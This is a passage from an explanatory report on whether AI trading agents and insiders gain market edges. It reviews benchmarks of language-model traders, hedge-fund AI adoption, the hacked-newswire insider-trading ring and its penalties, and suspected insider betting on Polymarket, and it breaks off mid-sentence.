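With the timing corrected, the agents in Wang's main benchmark had no privileged information apart from their memories, and they showed no trading edge. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This alone is weak evidence against an edge, because a year of daily returns is so noisy that a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant. The highest average alpha for any model in any period of the blind runs was 7.7% a year, for Llama 3.2 3B in 2020. This was the smallest model tested, and it usually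 bought one share and held it.

The average across all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these agents as a group probably had no meaningful edge. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random company in the same sector on the same day. The agents' results ranked on average at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill.

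All five models that traded regularly favoured shares with positive headlines, so the agents were reading the news. But headline tone had almost no relationship with returns over the following week. The agents' returns fell by 0.3 percentage points when Wang removed the headlines and by 2.2 points when Wang replaced them with headlines about the wrong companies. Both changes are within the margin of error.

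An agent can earn a high return without this kind of skill. In *AI cannot pick stocks* (2026), Klement describes a test by researchers at Tsinghua University in which AI models traded Chinese shares with the identifying details removed. From the start of 2024 to April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the main index, while Kimi, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, lost 24.2%. According to Wang, the Tsinghua team found that most of the agents' returns came from exposure to the market and to investment styles.

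Wang's negative result has clear limits. The models were small or mid-size, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Each model made one decision a week, without tools or long-term memory, from at most three headlines per company. The companies were among the largest in the US, whose shares thousands of analysts and trading firms follow, and all of them had survived to the present. Wang wrote both papers alone and built the software behind them. Wang has released the software and the recorded runs, which others can use to check the results, but not the licensed headlines.

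A weekly agent that trades the morning after a headline will almost certainly miss any profit that disappears within hours. Smaller companies are more promising than larger ones because fewer people read their news.

### Evidence that AI gives traders an edge

Lopez-Lira and Tang found that after the first reaction to a headline, prices kept drifting for one or two days in the direction GPT-4 had predicted. A strategy that bought shares with good overnight news and bet against those with bad news earned 34 basis points a day before trading costs. This edge came from public news that all postdated the model's training, so the model could not have remembered how prices moved.

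The drift was strongest for small companies and bad news. It was also stronger for news that takes some interpretation, such as share dealing by a company's own managers, and close to zero for earnings reports and clinical trials. Small companies' shares are expensive to trade, and Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs could exploit the pattern, such as market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times. The difference by company size helps reconcile the result with Wang's, which showed a much fainter drift in large companies. A trading cost of just 2.7 basis points on each purchase or sale would have wiped out the gains there.

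The strategy's annual Sharpe ratio also fell, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices came to reflect the news faster as more investors used language models, which economic theory would predict.

That explanation is plausible but does not fit the timing well, because the largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT launched only on 30 November 2022. The high starting figure may also have been partly luck, since an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from a single quarter has a typical error of about 2. The overall fall is about twice its typical error, so it is probably real, but adoption of AI may account for only part of it.

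Results from real investment firms are more favourable. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimated that nearly 60% of hedge funds were using generative AI by 2024, up from 21% in 2022. Funds that relied on it heavily earned risk-adjusted returns 2% to 4% a year higher than funds that relied on it little. These gains are large for an industry where most strategies lose their value as others copy them.

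Sheng and colleagues could not see directly which funds used AI, so they inferred it from trades. They measured how much of the change in a fund's holdings could be explained by ordinary financial data, and how much more could be explained by adding ChatGPT's reading of companies' earnings calls. If financial data explained 20% of the variation in a fund's trades and adding ChatGPT's reading raised this to 23%, the fund's reliance on AI would be 3 percentage points.

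A fund whose human analysts interpret earnings calls the way ChatGPT does would also score highly on this measure. That is less likely to explain the whole result, because the link between the measure and returns became stronger after ChatGPT's launch, and a survey of fund managers matched the estimates of who was using AI. But funds chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been improving in other ways at the same time.

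Small and young hedge funds did not see these gains, and neither did investment companies other than hedge funds. Funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained the most. A publicly available model therefore seems to have helped mainly those who could combine it with expertise, and perhaps data, that others lacked. This is consistent with Wang's advice that people who build a trading agent should supply the edge themselves and use the agent to trade on it.

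Longer-run data suggest that such advantages fade. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using AI beat other hedge funds in the early years, but that their lead later declined, even among the earliest adopters. Less skilled imitators entering the sample therefore cannot be the only reason. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, the data go back to the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, and the study identifies AI funds from the funds' own descriptions of their strategies. Some funds may have called themselves AI users for marketing purposes, which would make the measured advantage smaller.

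### Live trading

Live tests rule out look-ahead, but they take a long time to separate skill from luck because each day happens only once. ThinkAdvisor reports that public contests between AI traders tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose money.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a test in which University of Hong Kong researchers let leading models trade foreign currencies with no prescribed strategy. It reports that after six weeks, Qwen had gained nearly 10%, GPT had roughly broken even, Claude had lost money, and DeepSeek had lost 15.1%. An earlier contest, Alpha Arena, gave six models $10,000 each and ended in November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen also won that contest and ended with $12,231, DeepSeek came second with $10,489, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126.

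The two wins are weak evidence that Qwen models have a trading edge, because Qwen models also powered almost all the agents in a far larger record, and most of those agents lost money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of agents that members of the public set up on their company's platforms. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes) with real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of accounts made a profit, though fees of 2.3% on every trade made that difficult.

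The second group ran from June to August 2026 with much lower fees. Its agents mostly traded with play money at live prices, using contracts that allow leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies and other assets. By late July, they had lost $217,000, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for retail traders on the same exchange. Barton and colleagues drew the retail traders from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful ones. But the play-money accounts ignored some costs of real trading, which made the agents' results look better than they were.

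The agents had trouble managing their positions as well as forecasting. About 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, but almost half of those ended in a loss. Their typical leverage was five times in both calm markets and the most volatile ones, which repeats the bet-sizing mistakes seen in the newspaper game.

A stronger model might not have helped much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations from the platform with several leading models and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their decisions. Users' settings and the way the platform presented information affected the agents' behavior more than the choice of model did. For example, agents were 1.75 times as likely to buy the day's third-biggest gainer as the fourth-biggest, because the platform displayed only the top three.

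Attention has a similar effect on stock picks. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several models for share recommendations every day and recorded the answers before anyone knew the results. The models mainly recommended companies getting a lot of media coverage, and their portfolios earned no statistically significant excess return. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, reports that real-time assessments by an AI agent do predict share returns. Both results could be right, since an agent that searches for and weighs information may do better than a model asked for a list of good investments.

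## What traders earned from leaked announcements

From 2010 to 2015, the ring described earlier traded on stolen company announcements before they were published. Unlike the players in Elm Wealth's game, its traders had to choose among thousands of announcements, trade at whatever price the market offered, and avoid getting caught. Court documents and two academic studies show what they earned and how much of the news their trading revealed.

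### How the newswire scheme worked

US companies usually publish their results through a newswire, a firm that sends announcements to investors and the media at a set time. Companies typically upload the text in the late morning or early afternoon, and the newswire releases it after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. Anyone who could read the text on the newswire's servers before its release had a few hours to trade on it.

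Hackers based in Ukraine broke into the newswires Business Wire, Marketwired and PR Newswire. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine People Charged In Largest Known Computer Hacking And Securities Fraud Scheme*, they stole about 150,000 press releases and put them on servers abroad, where traders could log in and read them. The traders sent the hackers "shopping lists" of the announcements they wanted next and paid them partly with a share of the profits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2015) alleged that the hackers recruited traders with a video showing what they could steal. Some traders gave the hackers access to their brokerage accounts so the hackers could check they were getting the right percentage.

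The time traders had to act before an announcement was published varied widely. On 1 May 2013, a newswire held a company's profit warning for 36 minutes. The SEC alleged that the traders began betting against the shares ten minutes after the newswire received the warning and made $511,000. In October 2011, another company's results were on PR Newswire's server for almost six days. One of the traders opened a position about two hours after the upload and made $112,911 when the results came out.

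### What the trades earned

Estimates of the total profit depend on whom they cover. Prosecutors in the criminal case alleged gains of more than $30 million from trading ahead of more than 800 press releases, an average of nearly $40,000 per release. In its civil case against 32 defendants, the SEC alleged profits of more than $100 million over five years. It alleged that one investor, David Amaryan, and several affiliated companies made about $8.1 million of this.

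The most detailed public record concerns Vitaly Korchevsky, a former hedge fund manager. Prosecutors summarised his trades in a letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Vitaly Korchevsky* (2019). He made a net profit of about $15.0 million, including more than $8 million in 2011, his first year of trading on stolen releases. In his tax returns for 2009 and 2010, he called himself a mutual fund manager and declared total incomes of $1,760 and $2,197. The contrast suggests that most of his success came from the stolen releases, although tax returns are a poor measure of trading skill.

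Korchevsky's ten best trades earned $7.1 million, equal to nearly half of his net profit. The most profitable earned $2.3 million from an August 2011 announcement by the drug company Dendreon. He had closed eight of the ten positions by 10:13 a.m. on the first trading morning after the news came out.

Most of his successful trades lasted about a day. Trades he held for more than three days lost over $2.4 million overall, not counting 2014, when he and his partners no longer had access to the releases. One reason is that his advantage ended once the news was public, and other events then moved the price. But he may also have closed winning trades quickly and held on to losing ones, hoping they would recover, which would make long trades look worse than they were.

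Korchevsky's lawyers argued that part of his profit came from market movements unrelated to the stolen news. In response, prosecutors counted only trades lasting three days or less when they calculated his gain for sentencing. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because other news can move a share price within three days.

Traders had to act quickly because the same information was worthless soon after publication. Wu and colleagues tested a strategy that bought shares when both the earnings surprise and the text of the press release were good, and bet against them when both were bad. It opened each position at 9:45 on the morning after the announcement and closed it at the end of the trading day. After paying the gap between buying and selling prices, the strategy lost about 0.5% a day.

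### Which announcements the traders chose

Someone with a tip about a takeover usually knows to buy the target's shares, because the buyer will pay more than the current price. Levine (2019) points out in *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* that the newswire traders had a harder problem, because they had to decide which of thousands of stolen releases would move a price and in which direction, much as ordinary investors do after publication.

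Chloe Xie of Stanford used court transcripts and freedom-of-information requests to identify 1,029 earnings announcements the ring traded on. She compared them with 10,100 others that the same newswires released on the same days. The traders could have read those too, so they traded on only about 9% of the announcements available to them.

The traders were more likely to trade when the news was clear. According to the draft that Levine quotes, they were 40% more likely to trade when earnings and revenue both beat expectations or both fell short. When analysts' disagreement about a company was one standard deviation higher, the probability of a trade fell by 22%. Disagreement makes it harder to know what investors already expect, and so how they will react.

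The traders had only moderate success in finding the largest moves. Xie (2020), in *The signal quality of earnings announcements*, ranked the announcements by the share-price return that followed. After allowing for differences in how easy the shares were to trade, she found that 31% of the ring's trades were in the top or bottom tenth, compared with 20% if the ring had chosen at random. The shares the ring traded moved by an average of 5.15%, up or down, compared with 11.3% for shares in those two tenths.

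The ring passed up some opportunities deliberately because it preferred liquid shares, which traders can buy and sell in large amounts without moving the price much. A 15% move in a tiny company may earn less in total than a 5% move in a large one, and a big order in a rarely traded share is easier to notice.

Xie estimated the announcements' average signal-to-noise ratio at 0.4. If this is a ratio of variances, the R-squared is about 0.29 and the hit rate is 68% by the earlier formula. If it is a ratio of standard deviations, the R-squared is about 0.14 and the hit rate is 62%. Both hit rates are above the 56% for someone who knows only the earnings surprise, and the traders had the whole press release.

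The actual hit rate may have been higher. Levine reports that the SEC alleged a 77% success rate for some of the traders. That is plausible for people who bet only on the clearest news, but the figure may be too high, because the SEC compiled its list of trades to prove a case and profitable trades look more suspicious than losing ones.

Even imperfect foresight was very valuable. Suppose a trader is right 77% of the time and the price moves by 5.15% either way. The average gain per trade is then

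0.77 × 5.15% − 0.23 × 5.15% ≈ 2.8%

This figure is before costs and without leverage, for a position that usually lasted a day. A single trade would lose money 23% of the time, but ten independent trades of equal size would lose money overall only about 1% of the time. An insider at one company might get four such opportunities a year, while the newswire traders had thousands to choose from. An AI agent could have read every announcement in time and might have found good trades that the traders missed.

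### How much of the news reached prices early

The ring bought before good news and sold before bad news, which pushed prices towards the level they would reach after publication. In *Price revelation from insider trading*, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022) measured how far these trades moved prices, using the fact that the hackers repeatedly lost and regained access. According to their 2019 draft, the hackers could read Marketwired from 2010 to the end of 2013, PR Newswire at times between 2010 and 2012, and Business Wire for half of 2015.

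A company normally uses one newswire, so its announcements were exposed in some quarters and safe in others. The researchers compared the two groups across 43,687 announcements, using an extended version of the surprise regression:

overnight return = b × surprise + c × (surprise × exposed) + other terms

Here "exposed" is 1 if the hackers had access to the newswire at the time and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b measures how strongly prices normally respond overnight to a surprise, and c measures how much that response changes when the hackers had access. If the hackers' trades had already moved the price during the afternoon, less of the response should be left for the evening, so c should be negative.

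In one version of the regression, a surprise worth 1% of the share price normally went with an overnight return of about 1.43% (b = 1.426). When the announcement was exposed, the return was about 1.21% (c = −0.215), or 15% smaller. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, exposed and unexposed shares had moved by the same total amount by the end of the next trading day, because the exposed shares had made part of their move before the announcement.

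The 15% is the extra share of the usual overnight response that entered prices before publication, not the traders' return or the size of a price move. The margin of error is wide, from about 1% to 29%.

Two further results support the claim that the ring caused the early move. When the hackers had access, the share price in the afternoon before an announcement predicted the coming surprise much better than usual. Prices that morning, before most companies had uploaded their announcements, showed no such improvement. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, they also found no differences in size, analyst coverage or typical surprise between exposed and unexposed announcements.

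Effects varied widely around the average, because the ring ignored most of the announcements it could read. For the events that the SEC cited, prices reflected up to 50% of the news before publication, so a trader who arrived late in the afternoon could have missed half the profit. These trades probably had larger effects than the ring's typical trade, because they were the ones investigators noticed.

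The early price effect appeared only in shares with high institutional ownership and coverage by at least five analysts, according to the 2019 draft. This fits Xie's finding that the ring chose liquid shares and clear signals.

#### Numbers and text

Akey and colleagues also used machine learning to score how favourable the wording of each release was. Prices normally responded to this score overnight, and the response was about 16% weaker when the hackers had access. When the regression included both the earnings surprise and the text score, the weaker response to the text score remained clear, but the weaker response to the earnings surprise became less certain. The traders were evidently reading the releases as well as comparing earnings with forecasts.

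The text of an announcement mattered because weak guidance can outweigh good earnings. In *Newswire hacker case reveals how traders with private information make choices*, Charles Martineau says the ring avoided companies where the numbers and the text conflicted. In Wu and colleagues' statistical models, which covered a longer period, the text accounted for 52% of the predictive contribution and the earnings surprise for 48%.

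Some announcements moved share prices sharply. Align Technology, which makes dental braces, traded at no more than about $46 on the afternoon before its results in October 2013 and closed at $57.98 the next day. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, fell from above $82 to $64.60 after its results in April 2013. The ring bet correctly on the direction of both moves, using shares and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the share price).

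The traders on the other side seem to have noticed that something was wrong. When the hackers had access, trading volume was higher in the afternoon and market makers charged more to trade. The extra charge was too small to make the scheme unprofitable.

### Shorter leads in larger markets

The newswire traders had hours to read a document, but some leaks give traders a head start of only seconds. Until July 2013, Thomson Reuters sold the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index to high-speed traders two seconds before its other paying clients received it, and the public got it five minutes after those clients. Hu, Pan and Wang reported in 2017 that share-index futures had finished adjusting within those two seconds, so ordinary investors traded at prices that already reflected the figure. Only a computer that reacted almost at once could profit. Thomson Reuters suspended the arrangement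 during an investigation by New York's attorney general.

Kurov and colleagues found a longer lead in a 2019 study of US share-index and government bond futures around 21 economic releases that regularly move markets. For seven of the releases, prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes early, and this drift made up about half of the total price adjustment. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the profits in S&P 500 futures alone at about $20 million a year.

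That is about the same annual amount as the SEC alleged in the newswire case, but it may not all have come from leaks. Some traders might have predicted the figures from their own data, such as surveys of shops or factories, and price records alone cannot distinguish trades based on good forecasts from trades based on stolen figures.

A leak can also become public too quickly to be worth much. On 26 November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility accidentally published its economic forecast online nearly an hour before the chancellor's budget speech, revealing the main tax and spending measures. Journalists found the document and reported its contents within minutes, and the pound and government bonds swung as traders worked out what the measures meant. Anyone who opened the file first therefore had a lead of minutes over other traders, rather than nearly an hour.

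### Detection and penalties

The large number of trades made the newswire scheme profitable and easier to detect. One well-timed trade could be luck, but the chance of guessing right 77 times out of 100 is less than one in a million.

According to Akey and colleagues, the SEC developed software to find unusual price movements before announcements and to identify who had been trading. The traders had spread their positions over many accounts, but family and social ties linked the account holders. The traders had disguised payments to the hackers as purchases of building equipment. The arrest of one hacker in Mexico also helped investigators.

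Trading volume, volatility and the cost of trading all rose when the hackers had access, but the imbalance between buy and sell orders did not, so anyone relying on that common warning sign would have missed the scheme. Professional traders also appear to have responded to the unusual activity by trading more, which may have amplified the price movements and made the ring easier to find.

The penalties varied considerably:

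| Defendant | Profit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vitaly Korchevsky | About $15.0 million | 60 months in prison, $14.4 million forfeited and a $250,000 fine |
| Vladislav Khalupsky, a trader | Less than $700,000 | 48 months in prison |
| Alexander Garkusha, a trader who testified for the prosecution | About $136,000 | Time already served |
| Two defendants who settled with the SEC | $25 million (alleged) | $30 million |

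The first two sentences come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Hedge Fund Manager Sentenced to 60 Months’ Imprisonment*. The information on Garkusha comes from CyberScoop's *Key witness in press-release hacking case is sentenced to time served*, and the information on the settlement comes from Orrick's *Traders Who Allegedly Profited from Hacked News Releases Settle With SEC* (2015). An appeals court upheld Korchevsky's and Khalupsky's convictions in 2021, according to Justia's *United States v. Korchevsky*.

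Korchevsky's forfeiture and fine came to $14.65 million, slightly less than his net profit, so prison was his main punishment. His sentence was shorter than the 96 months prosecutors had requested. The two defendants who settled paid 1.2 times their alleged profit. A trader who expected that penalty and cared only about money would still profit on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 83% (1/1.2).

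The threat of prison changes that calculation for people within reach of US courts, but the threat was weaker for some members of the ring. Three of the nine criminal defendants were still at large in March 2019, and Ukraine did not extradite those who lived there.

### The traders nobody caught

Most evidence about illegal trading comes from people investigators caught. Traders who make large, obvious bets are more likely to attract attention, so the known cases could exaggerate typical profits. They could also understate what a careful trader can earn by placing small orders over a long period.

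The newswire case reduces this problem because the researchers know which announcements the hackers could read, whether or not anyone was charged with trading on them. Akey and colleagues' 15% estimate therefore includes the effect of trades that never appeared in court. They also found early price movements for exposed announcements outside the SEC's case, which suggests that some traders went undetected.

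Xie's results are more vulnerable to missing traders. The government alleged that more than 100 people had access to the stolen news, but the authorities had charged only about 20 traders by August 2015. Others in the network may have traded on some of the 10,100 announcements that the known traders passed over. If so, the whole network was less selective than the 9% figure suggests, and it may have traded ahead of more of the largest price moves.

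Leaks on this scale were probably rare, at least for US company earnings. Wu and colleagues found that, on average from 2006 to 2023, the wording of a press release did not predict how the share price moved on the day before publication. If many people had read releases early and traded heavily on them, the wording should have predicted that movement. Modest bets by a few traders would be too small to show up in such an average.

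## Insiders on prediction markets

Someone who knows how an event will turn out also knows what a prediction market contract on it will be worth, whereas the traders who stole company announcements still had to guess how investors would react.

### What a secret is worth

As before, a contract's expected profit is its true probability, p, minus its price, q. Dividing that by the price gives

expected return per dollar staked = p/q − 1

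The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives the example of a contract at 10 cents. A stake of $1,000 buys 10,000 contracts, which pay $10,000 if the event happens. The buyer need not be certain of winning to expect a large profit:

| True probability | Expected profit on $1,000 staked at 10 cents |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0 |
| 20% | $1,000 |
| 50% | $4,000 |
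| 77% | $6,700 |
| 100% | $9,000 |

The 77% in the table is the success rate the SEC alleged for some of the newswire traders. At their average gain of about 2.8% per trade, they would have needed about $240,000 in shares to expect the same $6,700. The contract's buyer also cannot lose more than the stake, so a temporary fall in the price cannot force the buyer to sell.

A secret is worth most when other traders think the event unlikely. At 90 cents, a buyer who is certain to win earns only 11%. Contracts on exact dates are usually cheap, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found in 56 Polymarket contracts about Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025:

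| Period the contract covered | Average price of "Yes" | Profit on a winning $1,000 bet at that price |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 cents | $9,000 |
| Up to a week | 25 cents | $3,000 |
| More than a week | 43 cents | $1,325 |

A person who knows only that an attack is coming would do better to buy a contract covering a longer period. Someone who knows the date can buy the cheaper, shorter contract, but loses the whole stake if the military postpones the attack by a day.

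### Bets on military operations

Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, helped plan the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, he joined the planning around 8 December 2025 and opened a Polymarket account on 26 December. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that Van Dyke staked about $33,934 in 13 trades and allegedly made $409,881, about 12 times his stake.

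Almost all of that profit came from one market. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026), he allegedly bought more than 436,000 "Yes" contracts on Maduro leaving power by 31 January, at an average of 7.4 cents each. The formula gives a profit of 436,000 × (1 − 0.074), or about $404,000.

Van Dyke also bet that the US would invade Venezuela and that President Trump would invoke war powers, and he allegedly sold those contracts after the raid. An insider who knows about a raid in advance may still not know whether it will count as an invasion under a contract's rules, and therefore whether the contract will pay out.

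Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, in the first insider trading trial to involve a prediction market. The main US insider trading rules cover securities such as shares, and most contracts on political events probably aren't securities. Prosecutors are instead relying partly on commodities law, and the judge has refused to dismiss the case over the argument that this law doesn't cover the contracts. The defence plans to argue that few people regarded such bets by soldiers as illegal.

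The evidence about the US-Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 is less direct. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, report that six new Polymarket wallets made about $1.2 million by buying "Yes" for as little as 10 cents in the hours before the strike. A wallet is an account on the public blockchain where Polymarket records its trades, so anyone can see what it bought but not who owns it. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, at 17 cents, and made about $553,000. The timing is suspicious, but a guess at that price would have paid off about one time in six, so the bet doesn't prove that the trader knew about the strike.

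The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found a similar pattern before the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites on Saturday 21 June 2025. Polymarket had separate contracts on whether a strike would come by Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday. Traders staked $164,292 on 19 large, low-priced bets on the last three dates, and placed only one such bet on the first two. Eight wallets made $1.8 million in total. Someone who merely expected a strike soon might also have favoured the later dates, but most of the bets came in the last hours before the attack.

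Mitts and Ofir report that Israeli authorities also indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket.

### Bets by technology company staff

Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, allegedly bet on the company's annual list of most-searched people after looking up the results in an internal tool. He risked $2.75 million and made a profit of about $1.2 million, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In September 2026, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

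Spagnuolo's return was only 44%, lower than Van Dyke's, even though Spagnuolo allegedly knew the answer and Van Dyke's plan could still have failed. The difference comes from the prices, because Spagnuolo put large sums on outcomes that traders already thought likely. One of his bets was on the singer D4vd, to whom most traders gave almost no chance of coming first, as OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports. But The Next Web (2026) reports that he also bet against two others coming first, with nearly $1 million against Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV.

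If "Yes" on a favourite costs 30 cents, "No" costs about 70 cents, and an insider who knows the favourite will lose can earn 43% by buying "No". An insider who knows the winner also knows that every other candidate will lose, so these bets let them use more money, although they earn less per dollar.

Mitts and Ofir also mention a trader who seemed to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's web browser. The suspicion is based on the trading pattern, so this case is much weaker evidence than the Google case.

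| Event | Stake | Profit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro's capture, one soldier | About $34,000 | About $410,000 | Trial starting, not-guilty plea |
| Strike on Iran, June 2025, eight wallets | $164,292 | $1.8 million | Suspicion based on trading records |
| Strike on Iran, February 2026, six wallets | Unknown | About $1.2 million | Suspicion based on trading records |
| Google search rankings, one engineer | $2.75 million | About $1.2 million | Charged, dismissal requested in September |

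### Searching for insiders across Polymarket

These cases became known because the bets were large and won. To find out how common informed trading is, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet and a market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about others. The score combined five signals:

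- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the same trader's usual bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how far the trader bet in only one direction

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations, which made about $143 million in what Mitts and Ofir call anomalous profit. The flagged combinations won 69.9% of the time, which they calculate is more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

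That figure is less decisive than it sounds because there are so many observations. If the bets were independent, a win rate of just 57% would be about 60 standard deviations above an even chance. The test makes pure chance very unlikely for the group as a whole, but it can't show that any particular winner had inside information.

Profit is also one of the five signals the screen uses to flag traders. If 1,000 people with no special knowledge each bought a different contract at 35 cents, and the prices were right, about 350 would win. A screen that picked only the profitable bets would have a 100% win rate. Mitts and Ofir's screen is less crude because it uses other signals too, but selecting on profit probably still explains some of the high win rate.

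Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they may have flagged coincidences, and that a winning bet may have been a hedge against a loss elsewhere. They still think their estimate of $143 million is almost certainly too low, because the screen leaves out positions below $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. But the estimate could be too high, since it may include the profits of lucky people and of skilled forecasters who used only public information.

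The Anti-Corruption Data Collective avoided part of this problem by choosing bets without looking at whether they won. It defined a long shot as at least $2,500 staked by one wallet within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. In all the markets that Polymarket had settled from January 2021 to mid-March 2026, it found 66,425 such bets:

| Type of market | Long shots that won |
|---|---|
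| All markets | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| What politicians will say | 23.6% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

If prices were accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should have won on average. Someone who bet the same amount on every military long shot, at the original bettor's price, would have made at least 0.518/0.35 − 1, or 48%, before costs.

This is stronger evidence of an edge than the 69.9% win rate, but it does not show where the edge came from. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective points out that long shots also do well when the public is wrong, as when Polymarket underestimated Donald Trump's chances in 2024. Military bets also tend to win together. The June 2025 strike alone produced 19 winning long shots, so a few surprising attacks could account for much of the 52%. Some bettors may also be good at reading public signs of an attack, such as evacuations and aircraft movements.

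The records of individual wallets show how many lucky traders such a search can pick up. In markets that depend on decisions by governments, armies or central banks, 18% of wallets won at least 90% of their long-shot bets. In markets on elections and approval ratings, where few people could know the result in advance, 11% did. Many of these wallets may have placed only one bet. If the 11% is a fair measure of how often wallets get such records without inside information, about three fifths of the near-perfect records in the first group of markets can be explained without it.

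The timing of the bets adds some support for the insider explanation. In military markets, winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in five of the last six two-hour periods before a market closed. But Polymarket can take time to close a market after an event, so some winners may have quickly read the first public reports.

### Following the insiders

Anyone can read Polymarket's trading records, so an insider's bet gives other traders information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that some AI bots look for signs of insider trading and alert their users to bet in the same markets. An AI agent could do the same without any inside information of its own.

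How much a copier can gain depends on how many of the suspicious bets come from people who really know. Suppose a share s of the bettors know that the event will happen, and the others win as often as the price q implies. The probability of the event, given that someone has placed such a bet, is then

p = s + (1 − s)q

If one bettor in five is an insider who knows the outcome, and the price was 10 cents, the probability that a bet wins is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. The insider expects to make 900%. An agent that copies the bet at 20 cents expects to make 40%. At 28 cents it expects to break even, and at higher prices it expects to lose money.

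The same formula suggests that at least a quarter of the bettors on the military long shots knew the outcome, if the others won no more often than prices implied. An agent that bought one contract after each of those bets would have broken even at an average price of about 52 cents. Across all markets, the break-even price would have been only 14 cents. The agent therefore needs to know which kinds of bet to copy, and it needs to buy before the price reaches the break-even level.

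Large traders seem to copy other traders. In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective sorted 12,355 wallets that had placed long-shot bets. It labeled 556 of them "Orcas" because they bet on only one or two types of market and won at least 75% of those bets. It also identified 3,278 high-volume traders, or "whales", and 760 bots.

The group's summary of the findings, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, reports that before the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, whales and bots piled into positions that Orcas had taken first. This pattern is consistent with copying, but all three groups could instead have reacted to the same public news at different speeds.

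Orcas had an average return of 132%, while whales lost 2% and bots lost 1%. The Orcas' return is high partly by definition, because the group contains only wallets that usually won. More than half of them placed their first long shot within two days of opening an account, which is more telling because it was not part of the definition. The whales' and bots' losses suggest that size and automation aren't enough to make money. They don't show that copying fails, because they are averages for whole accounts, which may have made many other kinds of bet.

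An agent must also recognise insiders before the outcome is known. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, points out that Mitts and Ofir's screen can't do this, since a bet's profit and its distance from the end of the market become clear only afterwards. Nechepurenko proposes training a live detector on past markets, using a measure of how much of the final price movement came before the news:

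leakage = (price when the news broke − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 10 cents, stands at 37 cents when the news breaks and pays $1, the leakage is 0.27/0.90, or 30%.

In a pilot with 725 markets, the score did not distinguish markets where insiders were plausible from a comparison group. The test was weak because Nechepurenko did not know when the news reports came out and assumed that each appeared 24 hours before the market resolved. The score also did not suit most of the known insider cases, which involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline. The price of such a contract should fall as the deadline approaches, so a steady price may be a sign of informed buying. Nechepurenko has since proposed a version that accounts for this expected decline, and concludes that a detector also needs information about traders' wallets, such as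 their age and source of funds.

An AI agent that tracks insiders' wallets is making better use of public information, and rivals can track the same wallets. The agent may gain an edge by following thousands of markets at once and reacting within seconds. But once traders are known to copy new accounts that make large bets, someone could open such an account, wait for the copiers to push the price up, and sell to them.

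### The money on the other side

An insider's profit comes from other traders' losses. When someone buys a new "Yes" contract for 10 cents, another trader must put up 90 cents for "No", and the winner takes the whole dollar. An insider can therefore make no more than other traders are willing to risk at the available prices.

Suppose an insider who is certain of the outcome finds these offers:

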